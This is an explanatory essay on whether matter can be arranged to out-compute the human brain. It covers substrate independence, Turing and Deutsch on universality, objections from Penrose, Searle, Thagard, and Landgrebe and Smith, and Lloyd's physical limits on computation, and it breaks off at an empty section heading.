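# Whether matter can be arranged to out-compute the human brain, and what this implies for the limits of AI

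## The 2014 argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do by thinking. A basic question is whether some other arrangement of matter could compute more than a human brain does. In 2014, four scientists answered that there is "no physical law precluding particles from being organised" to perform "even more advanced computations than the arrangements of particles in human brains". This is a modest claim about physics, but it is easily misread as implying that machines will outthink people, that they will do so soon, or that nothing limits what they can do.

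The four were Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*; and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Their article, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014 and was prompted by a Hollywood film then in cinemas. The Huffington Post had run a version by 22 April, titled *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, with the same sentence in American spelling.

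The remark about particles was meant to make a warning credible. Hawking and his co-authors began by saying that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They discussed autonomous weapons and economic upheaval, then looked further ahead and made the remark. Immediately afterwards they described an "explosive transition", in which machines of superhuman intelligence repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good in 1965. They closed by complaining that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the subject. A notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) described the article as a call for more research on the possible risks of AI. The physics supports that call only by answering the objection that superhuman machines are impossible. Hawking and his co-authors based their case for urgency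 on other evidence, such as self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show Jeopardy! and record investment.

### The argument in steps

The authors offered a sentence and not a derivation. Written out, the reasoning that leads from it to a conclusion about machines runs as follows:

1. Thinking depends on information processing.
2. Information processing depends on how the parts of a system are organised, and not on what the parts are made of.
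3. Physical law does not cap organisation at the level of the human brain.
4. So machines that compute more than a human brain does are possible.

The 2014 sentence contains only the claim about physical law. That claim covers particles of any kind, so a larger brain grown from living tissue would satisfy it. It extends to silicon only with the added claim that organisation matters and material does not. It is a claim about intelligence, as opposed to arithmetic, only if thinking depends on information processing.

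Wilczek and Tegmark supplied the missing steps elsewhere. In *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, Wilczek (2015) argued that if mind emerges from matter, then "all intelligence is machine intelligence", and natural intelligence differs from artificial intelligence only in how it is made. He qualified the word "only", noting that brains run many noisy analogue units in parallel, while most computers run much faster digital units in series. Tegmark gave nearly the whole argument in one remark to The Guardian, which MIT News reprinted. He described intelligence as information processing that particles carry out as they move, and added that no law of physics forbids building machines more intelligent than people.

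Hawking's own version of the argument skips a step. In a 2016 speech, which appears in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he said he saw "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers can in theory emulate human intelligence "and exceed it". The premise supports emulation, but it does not establish that intelligence greater than the brain's is possible.

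There is good reason to think the 2014 sentence is true, since it needs only one physically possible arrangement of matter that does somewhat more than a brain. Anyone who denies it must hold that evolution stopped exactly at a physical maximum. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered two forms of that objection: that humans are as intelligent as any system could be, or that they are at a local peak with no easy path to anything higher. He thought neither had much initial plausibility, though he did not claim to have refuted them. The local-peak form would not contradict the 2014 sentence, because a hard path is still physically possible.

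Chalmers's own argument claims more and is easier to challenge. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of law-governed parts, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI. He concluded that there will be AI, barring "defeaters" (disasters, disinclination or active prevention). This is a prediction, whereas the 2014 sentence only removes an obstacle. He also saw that he needed separate premises to get past the human level, because beyond a certain point a better emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent one. The writer Sam Harris relied on a similar list in a 2016 talk, which Davey (2016) summarised in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, but he added the premise that people will continue to improve their intelligent machines. This let him call superintelligent AI inevitable, but the added premise is a forecast about human behaviour and does not follow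 from the laws of physics.

### Substrate independence

Philosophers and physicists call the second premise substrate independence, meaning that the same computation can run on different materials. Tegmark explained the idea fully for general readers in *Life 3.0* (2017), where he defined a computation as a transformation of one memory state into another. More generally, a physical system computes when it transforms inputs into outputs according to a rule that one can state without naming the system's material. Squaring a number and choosing a chess move from a board position are both computations in this sense.

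Tegmark's example of how matter computes is a NAND gate, a device that takes two bits (each a 0 or a 1) and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. One can be built from two switches in series with a battery and an electromagnet. When both switches are closed, current flows and the magnet pulls a third switch open; otherwise the third switch stays closed. Transistors can follow the same rule with voltages. Enough NAND gates, suitably wired, can compute any well-defined function of a fixed number of bits, so a material that can form NAND gates can be arranged to compute any such function. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that some machines are universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can run any program that any other computer can run.

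Tegmark concluded from this that "it's not the particles but the pattern that really matters", and that intelligence does not require flesh, blood or carbon atoms. He compared computation to sound. A physicist can work out how a sound wave fades and echoes from its speed alone, without knowing what air is made of. In a short essay of the same year, *Substrate-Independence*, he added that a substrate is still necessary, since there is no sound without a gas and no computation without matter that can form logic gates, connected neurons or some equivalent. He also extended the thesis to conscious experience, which the 2014 argument does not require.

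Universality concerns which programs a machine can run given enough time and memory. It implies that universal machines made of different materials can run the same programs, but not that any of them is better than a brain. If the definition of computation already leaves out the material, then computation is independent of material almost by definition, and the real dispute is whether thinking consists of computation in that sense. Critics challenge that claim, and some also object about efficiency. *The case against medium independence* (2024) argues that a system indifferent to its material is never the most efficient way to process information.

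Another question is what counts as computing. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of temperatures, and one could label them 0, 1, 0, 1 and say the rock is flipping a bit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes a common remedy, which is to require that the system would also have followed the rule from other starting states. A logic gate meets this requirement, but the rock does not, because its next temperature depends on the sun.

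### Units for brains and machines

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron signals to another. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or more than a thousand per neuron. Synapses differ in strength, and learning changes those strengths.

Engineers measure a computer's work in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on two floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so it measures speed, unlike a synapse count, which measures size. Tegmark estimates that one FLOP takes about 100,000 elementary logical operations. Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for the brain is a conversion that depends on assumptions about what a synapse does.

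The last term, "parameter", refers to a number in an artificial neural network that training adjusts. The network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes a number on. These weights are most of the network's parameters. People often compare parameters with synapses because both govern how strongly one unit affects another. The comparison is loose, because a synapse is living tissue rather than a single stored number.

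### What "more advanced" could mean

The 2014 argument leaves open in what respect the computations would be more advanced. "More advanced" could mean faster, larger, more efficient, or able to do more kinds of task, and a machine can outperform a brain in one of these respects but fall short in another.

Machines have their clearest lead in speed. Wilczek (2019), in *Ecology of Intelligence*, compared a transistor's 10 billion operations per second with the roughly 40 images per second at which people start to see a film as continuous motion. The ratio is 250 million, though he put it at more than a billion. The comparison is also uneven because it matches a single component with a whole visual system. Still, nobody disputes that electronic parts switch far faster than neurons.

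The comparison is less clear-cut for size. Tegmark estimated that the strengths of a brain's synapses amount to about 100 terabytes of information, and wrote in 2017 that the best computers could already store more than any biological system. If "more advanced" meant more memory, engineers had more or less achieved what the 2014 sentence described. But the brain had more connections. Wilczek counted perhaps a hundred for a unit in a chip and thousands for a neuron.

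Efficiency means getting the same computation from less energy, material or space. A machine could be faster than a brain but less efficient if it needed a power station to run. Wilczek judged the brain to be more compact than computers because it uses all three dimensions, whereas chips are nearly flat.

That leaves the range of tasks a system can do, which is what most people care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes range from speed by comparing everyday machines. A supercomputer is faster than a laptop, doing in minutes what would take the laptop decades, but a laptop can do some things that a calculator cannot do even in principle. We should not expect an AI to differ from a person in this second way, because a person with unlimited paper and patience could follow any program by hand. The difference that matters is in which tasks each can complete in practice,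 with the methods and time it has.

Raw computing power is the wrong measure of that gap. Tegmark defined intelligence as "ability to accomplish complex goals" and declined to reduce it to one number. He would call one program more intelligent than another only if it is at least as good at every goal and better at one or more. By that standard, running the same program on a faster computer makes it more intelligent only if lack of time had limited its performance. Chalmers likewise assumed that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, and in 2010 he judged that the main bottleneck in AI was software.

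The line between speed and ability blurs when the difference in speed is extreme. In Davey's summary, Harris imagined a machine no smarter than a team of MIT researchers but a million times faster, which would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. No human team could do that much work, so in practice the machine could do things the researchers could not. But the example assumes a program as good as the researchers, which speed alone would not have provided.

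### What "possible" could mean

When someone calls a machine possible, they may mean that physics permits it, that people could build it by known means, or that it is likely to exist by a given date. Each claim needs different evidence. A physicist can determine whether a design breaks a conservation law without knowing whether any factory could make it, and engineers may know how to build a machine that nobody will fund.

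In the 2014 sentence, Hawking and his colleagues claim only that physics permits a machine that out-computes the human brain. Elsewhere in the article, they predicted that recent achievements "will probably pale against what the coming decades will bring", but they based this on investment and a maturing body of theory, not on physical law.

Wilczek's views illustrate how separate the three are. In 2019, five years after signing the article, he said that people "could in principle reproduce everything that goes on in a brain". He thought it could not yet be done, because "the engineering substrate just isn't there", and he expected AI to take "decades, if not centuries" to surpass human intelligence. None of this contradicts what he had signed. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, which counts against his timeline but not against the claim about physics. Likewise, the fact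 that physics allows the required arrangement of particles is not evidence that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years. That prediction needs evidence about machines and methods.

The authors were less careful in the clause just before their remark about particles and brains. They wrote, "Looking further ahead, there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", and offered the remark as the reason. But the remark does not support that claim. A car can outrun a horse and still have a top speed. Likewise, even if matter can be arranged to out-compute the brain, there may still be a higher limit on what it can achieve.

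Computing does have fundamental limits. Edge's *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?* (2001) introduced the work of the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd, who had published a paper in Nature the year before calculating the limits that physical law places on computers. Tegmark cited Lloyd's result in 2017 as a "fundamental limit", though one far above any existing machine. There are also mathematical limits, since most functions cannot be computed by any digital computer, however fast. The authors may have meant only that nothing fundamental stands between today's machines and superhuman ones, and that is the fair reading of a newspaper article about a film. As written, though, the clause covers everything anyone might want a machine to achieve, and the next sentence supports only the narrower claim about brains.

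## Whether other materials can compute what a brain computes

The best support for substrate independence, the premise needed to apply the 2014 argument to silicon, comes from the theory of computation. Almost everyone accepts the part of that theory about what people can calculate by following rules. Only a bolder extension, about what any physical system can do, applies to the brain.

### Turing machines and universality

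In 1936 Alan Turing set out to describe what a clerk does when calculating with pencil and paper. His idealised machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table of rules specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. To add 2 and 3, written as strokes with a plus sign between them, the machine moves right until it finds the plus sign and replaces it with a stroke. Then it goes to the end of the row and erases one stroke, which leaves five.

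Each table defines a machine for one job. Turing found that a single universal machine can do the job of any of them. Its tape holds another machine's table, written in code as a program, followed by that machine's input, and the universal machine carries out the coded rules one by one. Universality strictly requires unlimited memory, so a laptop is universal only up to the limit of its storage.

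Very simple systems can be universal. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970, each cell of a square grid is on or off, and four rules determine its next state from the states of its eight neighbours. Conway played it with plastic counters on a Go board. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) note in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis* that some patterns of hundreds of thousands of cells behave like universal Turing machines. Better hardware can make a universal machine faster or give it more room, but it doesn't add to the functions the machine can compute.

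The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is that a universal Turing machine can compute any function that a person could work out by following a definite procedure. Nobody can prove it, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea. The main evidence is that Church, Turing and Kurt Gödel arrived at very different definitions of computation that cover the same functions.

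### From pencil and paper to physics

A thesis about clerks does not cover the brain, because a brain does much that nobody knows how to write down as a procedure. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger thesis in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). His principle is that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". The simulation is perfect in that, with the right program, nobody could tell the computer from the system by preparing inputs and measuring outputs. To work by finite means, the computer must operate in steps, change only a finite part of itself at each step, and follow a rule that has a finite description.

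If the principle is true, it applies to the brain, because a brain is a finite physical system. Some program would then make a universal computer respond to signals from the senses as a given brain does, sending the same signals to the muscles with the same probabilities. Those signals would include the ones that produce everything the person would say or write. The brain need not be a computer for this to be true, just as astronomers can simulate the orbits of planets without assuming that planets calculate anything.

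Turing's machine fails Deutsch's test under classical physics because classical quantities vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer and showed that it could perfectly simulate any system whose quantum description has a finite number of dimensions. His machine does some tasks faster than Turing's, but computes no additional functions of whole numbers. An ordinary computer can imitate it to any desired accuracy, though very slowly. The difference between a perfect and a very accurate simulation hardly matters for a brain, because brains are warm and noisy and would not respond identically twice.

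Deutsch regarded his principle as a claim about nature, comparable to the conservation of energy. He argued that even addition is computable only because the laws of physics "happen to" permit objects that behave like adding machines. He left open whether the principle is true of our universe.

Copeland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion three decades later. They distinguished a modest thesis, about physical systems that compute, from a bold one, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any required accuracy. The argument about brains needs the bold thesis. They called its truth an open empirical question and said there was no known evidence against it. The proposed counterexamples are exotic. One uses a huge rotating black hole to let a computer run forever while only an hour passes for an observer. Nothing like this happens in a brain, so a brain could violate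 the thesis only in some other way.

### One sum in three materials

Philosophers reached a similar view, called multiple realizability, which holds that different physical arrangements can realise the same state or process. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical to a particular state of the human brain, because an octopus, whose nervous system is very different, can presumably feel pain too. He held that a state counts as pain because of its role in linking stimuli, other mental states and behaviour. In the 1970s Jerry Fodor extended the point to other sciences. Laws about money, for example, hold whether people pay with coins, cheques or strings of shells.

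Adding two binary digits is a simple case. The answer has two digits, a carry and a sum. The carry is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the sum is 1 only if exactly one input is 1. So 1 plus 1 gives a carry of 1 and a sum of 0, which is how binary represents two. At least three materials can do this addition.

| Material | What stands for a 1 | How it produces the carry | How it produces the sum |
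|---|---|---|---|
| Relays | Current in a coil, which moves a switch | Two switches in series, so that current flows only if both close | Two switches wired like the pair on a staircase light, so that current flows only if exactly one has moved |
| Transistors | A high voltage | Two NAND gates | Four NAND gates, one of them shared with the carry |
| Idealised neurons | A cell firing | A cell that fires only when both inputs fire | A cell that either input can set off, unless the carry cell blocks it |

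Engineers have built the first two. Konrad Zuse completed the first working general-purpose, program-controlled digital computer in Berlin in 1941. After the war he sold relay machines, and later transistor machines. The neurons in the table are simplified units like those Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Real neurons are more complicated, and nobody has shown that a person adding 1 and 1 uses such a circuit. The example shows that cells with these properties could add, and that the three devices would compute the same function even though they have almost nothing physical in common, but it does not show that everything a brain does is like addition.

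### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts the ordinary Church–Turing thesis but denies that human understanding stays within its bounds. His argument concerns proofs that a calculation never ends. For example, every whole number is the sum of four squares, so a program that searched for an exception would run forever. As Penrose (2012) put it in his *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, the reasoning is roughly this:

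1. Suppose that some program captures every method by which mathematicians can prove that a calculation never ends.
2. If they know the program and trust it, they must also believe that it will never prove a contradiction.
3. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent program of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.
4. So the mathematicians can see the truth of something that the program cannot prove, and it did not capture all their methods after all.

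Penrose concluded that understanding is not computable. The known laws of physics seem to be computable, so he looked for an explanation in unknown ones. His candidate is the process by which a quantum system in a mixture of possible states settles into one of them. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that tiny protein tubes inside neurons use this process. He acknowledged that this would require quantum effects at body temperature far beyond what physicists expect from standard calculations.

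The argument's weak point is its assumption that mathematicians know and trust the program their brains run. A brain might run a procedure that nobody knows, or one that makes mistakes. Turing had already observed that the theorem limits only machines that must never give a wrong answer. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that the ideal they aim at is what matters. He also argued against an unknown procedure, saying that natural selection was unlikely to have given our ancestors an algorithm for advanced mathematics that they never used.

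This last reply is an unconvincing judgement of likelihood. Penrose himself explained mathematical insight as a product of a general capacity for understanding, which evolution would have favoured. Someone who thinks that capacity is computable can give the same explanation.

Copeland and colleagues also argued that Penrose's reasoning would rule out every definite mechanism, including whatever new physics he hoped to find. Turing had imagined "oracle machines", which have an extra operation that no ordinary computer can perform, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Penrose's steps work equally well against a trusted oracle machine, and against more powerful ones. Penrose saw the difficulty, and wrote in 2012 of a "never-ending capability" to stand back from any structure, adding that it was hard to imagine how a physical theory could include it. Copeland and colleagues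 still regarded an uncomputable brain as a serious possibility, but found "not a shred of empirical evidence" for it.

In *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* (2001), the physicist John Collins disputed a different step of Penrose's argument. The mathematics behind it applies to a program that receives one input and then runs without further input. A simulated mathematician would need to ask questions and learn from the answers, so someone would have to record the answers in advance and add them to the program. But the theorem to be proved is about the program itself, so adding the recordings changes the theorem, and perhaps also the questions the mathematician would ask. Collins concluded that nobody could build the exact program the argument requires. This objection is narrower because it depends on how the simulated mathematician gets its information.

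Even if Penrose were right, the 2014 sentence could still be true. His argument would rule out matching human understanding with a digital computer, but not with some other arrangement of particles. He held that brains work by the same physical laws as everything else, so an engineer could in principle build a device that exploited those laws too.

### Searle and the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could behave just like a person who understands and still understand nothing. In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in strings of symbols. The man looks up their shapes in the book and passes other symbols out. He does not know that the strings coming in are questions and the ones going out are answers, which Searle stipulated are as good as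 a native speaker's. The man does not understand Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it does not understand Chinese either.

The story has a short argument behind it. A program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their form, whereas thoughts are about things. Form alone does not give symbols meaning, so no program is enough by itself to produce a mind.

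Some critics answer that the man is only part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the room has no more access to the symbols' meanings than the man does. Others argue that the program could understand Chinese if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms. Searle replied that the cameras would only supply more uninterpreted symbols. Neither exchange settles the matter. A single neuron does not understand Chinese either, so one part's failure to understand does not show that the whole system fails to.

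This dispute does not need to be settled to determine what machines can do, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If the room can answer any question that a Chinese-speaking chemist could, it can give the same chemical advice. Searle expected computers to become much better at simulating human behaviour, but he considered this irrelevant to whether they have minds.

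Searle also did not think that minds require human tissue. He allowed that Martians with green slime in their heads might think, provided the slime had causal powers equal to those of a brain. But he denied that running the right program is sufficient for having a mind.

Searle also observed that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. The comparison works less well when the product is information. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport argued in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that an emulation of an information-based process can be the real thing. A pocket calculator may only imitate a clerk's arithmetic, but it still produces the correct total.

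Arguments about machine consciousness don't settle what machines can do, for a similar reason. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, concluded that conscious AI is unlikely on current paths and becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. This would limit what an unconscious machine can do only if some task required conscious experience. Penrose believed that understanding requires consciousness. If he is right, unconscious machines should fail at tasks that need understanding, and researchers can look for such failures without first deciding what consciousness is.

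### Thagard and energy

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (2022) argued that substrate independence is false because real computers, unlike abstract ones, need energy. He reasoned that information processing depends on energy, and that how a system obtains and uses energy depends on its material, so information processing depends on material. He acknowledged that this is not a strict deduction, because "depends on" may not be transitive, and claimed only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

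Many of Thagard's cases concern efficiency. Brains use far less power than conventional computers would need to simulate them, and engineers have built chips with neuron-like parts partly to reduce the power needed. In his extreme example, a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow and fragile, and use too much energy, to be useful. Speed matters because an animal that took too long to recognise a predator would be killed even if its brain computed the right answer. Thagard also doubted that surgeons could replace a brain's neurons with silicon one by one, as some philosophers imagine, because the chips would have to match the cells in size and timing while using a different source of energy.

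These are good reasons to think that material affects what is practical, as the argument against medium independence also suggests. They do not show that different materials compute different functions. A relay adder and a transistor adder compute the same sum, though they use very different amounts of energy. A machine can also outperform a brain without being as efficient, because a data centre can buy electricity from a power station, while an animal has to find its own food.

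Thagard argued that energy requirements undermine the use of substrate independence to show that AI is feasible, but he allowed that engineers might achieve full AI by methods that ignore how human minds work. His objection is therefore mainly about what people can practically build, and much less about what physics permits.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, argues that AI with human-level general intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. As Rapaport reconstructs their argument, engineering such intelligence would require emulating the human brain in software, and that would take a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They hold that nobody can model complex systems like the brain well enough.

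They gave technical reasons for the last step. A complex system's behaviour depends on more than its most recent history, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. Statistical models fitted to its past behaviour therefore fail to predict its future. They added that any approximation will drift exponentially away from reality. Even turbulent flow, which they counted among the simplest complex systems, cannot be modelled exactly.

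Rapaport objected that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that nobody knows how to build such a model. They argued that present methods fail, and cited eminent physicists who doubted that mathematics would advance radically enough. But they offered no proof of impossibility comparable to the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport remarked that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, yet their descendants invented it.

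A computer may be able to simulate a system even when no convenient equation predicts its behavior. *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, by the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2025), uses the term "computational irreducibility" for systems whose future can be worked out, in general, only by applying their rules step by step. A computer can still apply those rules, although finding them and measuring the starting state may be extremely hard.

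The exponential drift also matters less than it seems to. Small errors ruin a weather forecast because it has to match tomorrow's actual weather, but a simulated mind only has to do something that a competent person might do. Penrose, who argued that minds are not computable, likewise held that chaos is a serious problem for predicting the actual outcome but may not be a problem for producing a plausible one.

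Rapaport's other reply was that AI does not have to copy a brain. He quoted the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still do not understand feathers. The result does not have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith wanted self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and they are the sensible comparison. People also act on incomplete models of the world, and would be overwhelmed if they had to take everything into account.

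Landgrebe and Smith thought nobody could collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. In 2023 Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did respond this way, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Language models have improved greatly since then. This is strong evidence against the claim that fluent conversation requires a mathematical theory of the brain.

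### What "beyond the brain" means for universal machines

If these objections fail, it is unclear how either people or computers could compute something the other could not. Both are universal in Turing's idealised sense, since a person could follow any program by hand.

The most general form of this equality is Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, which holds that, above a low threshold of complexity, systems generally perform computations as sophisticated as any that are possible. He proposed it in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) as a new law of nature, under which nothing in the universe can carry out more sophisticated computations than Turing machines or systems like the Game of Life. He based it partly on his success in modelling natural processes with such systems, which is suggestive but does not rule out physical processes that perform more sophisticated computations.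 If the principle holds, then in this one sense a future AI will be no more advanced than a human brain or a suitable pattern of counters on a Go board.

That conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds. In his essay on bigger brains, Wolfram wrote that if the subject were computation in general, "there wouldn't really be much to talk about". But a brain has the more specific job of reducing signals from a few million sensors to a single stream of decisions about what to do next. Much of the world is computationally irreducible, so a brain succeeds by finding the regularities that allow short cuts, which Wolfram calls "pockets of computational reducibility". Concepts, words and scientific laws capture such regularities.

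A larger brain, or an AI that works like one, could exploit more of them. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, and a larger mind might handle millions of concepts. Adults can hold about five to seven items in working memory, and a mind that could hold more might follow more deeply nested sentences and chains of abstraction. It might also notice connections between fields that no single person has time to learn. Wolfram's most concrete example is that people learned to control helicopters but could not manage aircraft with four rotors until digital controllers took over most of the work. The essay is informed speculation, but it shows how one mind could go well beyond another without computing anything uncomputable for the other.

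Deutsch drew a more confident conclusion about people in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argued that they are already "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. On this view, no AI will ever have ideas that are beyond people in the way that human ideas are beyond cats. An AI may think faster and remember more, but people can use computers to make up for those differences.

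Deutsch's claim goes beyond the physics of his 1985 paper. A laptop with no software is universal in Turing's sense but produces no explanations, so a machine that can run any program can't necessarily find good explanations. His claim depends on an additional theory about human creativity, which may be right but hasn't been tested the way physicists test a law.

Even if he is right, universal machines can differ enormously in speed and memory. Suppose a laptop performs 100 billion arithmetic operations in a second. A person doing one operation per second, without sleep or mistakes, would need about 3,200 years to reproduce that second of work, and a great deal of paper for the intermediate results. The person can do what the laptop does only in the logician's sense that, with unlimited time and paper, they could compute the same results.

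Learned skill matters just as much. Two identical computers are equally universal, but only the one with a strong chess program will beat a grandmaster. A novice could carry out that program by hand and play equally well, though a single game might take longer than a lifetime. Universality guarantees that a machine can run a program once someone has written it or training has produced it, but it doesn't help find the program.

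So the more advanced computations that Hawking and his co-authors wrote about must be more advanced in speed, memory or method. Deutsch could reply that a person who uses a fast machine gains its speed and memory. But if the machine also supplies the method, and the person could not check its reasoning in a lifetime, the machine is doing something the person cannot do in practice.

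## Physical limits on computation and how far the brain falls below them

Energy limits how fast a machine can compute, entropy limits how much it can store, and the speed of light limits how quickly its parts can exchange signals. These physical limits apply whatever the machine is made of and whatever program it runs. Erasing information also releases a minimum amount of heat. The brain is so far below the limits on speed and memory that no reasonable correction would bring it near them. It is closer to the limit on erasure, but estimates of how close differ by a factor of about 100 million.

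### Energy limits speed

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd asked what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop", could do if it were limited only by the laws of physics. The answer depends on a few constants of nature, so he did not have to guess at future technology.

A computer has to change state to compute. When a bit flips from 0 to 1, the device must end in a state that a measurement could reliably tell from the one it started in. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any such change. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy. The new state becomes fully distinguishable from the old one only when these parts have moved far enough out of step, which can happen faster when the system has more energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system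 with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs a time of at least πħ/(2E), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds.

An operation that takes time Δt needs energy E ≥ πħ/(2Δt), so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. Splitting the work among many parts doesn't raise the total. If a thousand logic gates share the energy equally, each runs a thousandth as fast as a single gate with all of it.

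A kilogram of matter can supply at most its mass times the square of the speed of light, or 9 × 10^16 joules of energy. Putting that into the formula gives about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

### Entropy limits memory, and light limits communication

A system that can be in any of W distinguishable states can store log2 W bits, so a system with eight states can store three bits. Physicists measure the number of states with entropy, S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Dividing a system's greatest possible entropy by k ln 2 therefore gives its memory in bits.

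To estimate that entropy, Lloyd imagined the whole kilogram turned into light inside a one-litre box. The light would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and enough entropy to store about 2 × 10^31 bits. Nobody knows exactly which particles would be present under such conditions, but even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold.

Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the ultimate laptop. In that time each bit could flip about ten billion times, so the parts would have to do most of their work without exchanging signals. The computer would therefore be much better suited to problems that divide into many independent pieces than to problems in which every step needs the result of the last.

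Making the computer smaller would help with those, since signals would travel shorter distances. Lloyd considered the extreme case of a kilogram compressed into a black hole about 10^-27 metres in radius. It would perform as many operations per second as before, and a signal could travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip. But its memory would fall to about 4 × 10^16 bits, and it would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they do not have, to determine whether a black hole could compute at all.

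Later work has lowered some of these figures. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the speed limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation. For a computer made of ordinary atoms, the correction is only about a factor of ten.

### A bound and not a design

In a 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match a human brain. Lloyd counted elementary logical operations rather than FLOPs. At Tegmark's rate of about 100,000 logical operations per FLOP, Carlsmith's estimate converts to about 10^20 logical operations per second.

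| System | Logical operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain (rough estimates) | 10^20 | 10^15 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10^40 | 10^25 |
| One kilogram turned entirely into energy, in one litre | 5 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^31 |
| One kilogram compressed into a black hole | 5 × 10^50 | 4 × 10^16 |

Nobody should expect to build the machine in the third row. Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion and remarked that "packaging issues alone" made the limit unlikely to be reached. Errors would be as serious a problem, because a computer has to get rid of them as heat. Even with only one error per ten billion operations, the ultimate laptop would have to shed heat at about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. It would use up the energy equivalent of its own mass within a nanosecond.

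Ordinary matter is a fairer comparison. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and small quantum computers already store bits on single nuclei and flip them as fast as the energy of the interaction allows. These computers are much slower than the ultimate laptop because most of their energy remains in the form of mass. If all the nuclei in a kilogram could work this way, they would perform about 10^40 operations per second. Getting data in and out would still be a serious problem. Reading even 10^23 bits through a single channel that carries 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

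The bound also counts operations regardless of whether they are useful. Lloyd estimated that two heavy nuclei colliding in a particle accelerator perform about 10,000 operations on about 10,000 bits, but he did not expect anyone to use such collisions for word processing. A kilogram of matter may go through an enormous number of distinguishable states without producing the answer to any question someone has asked.

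The gap is nevertheless so wide that the 2014 claim about particles could hold even if the estimate for ordinary matter were far too high. Dividing that estimate by 10^18 would still leave a figure a hundred times the estimate for the brain. The calculation doesn't show that anyone could build a machine in that space, or what it would cost to run. Energy use is a better guide to running costs.

### The cost of erasing a bit

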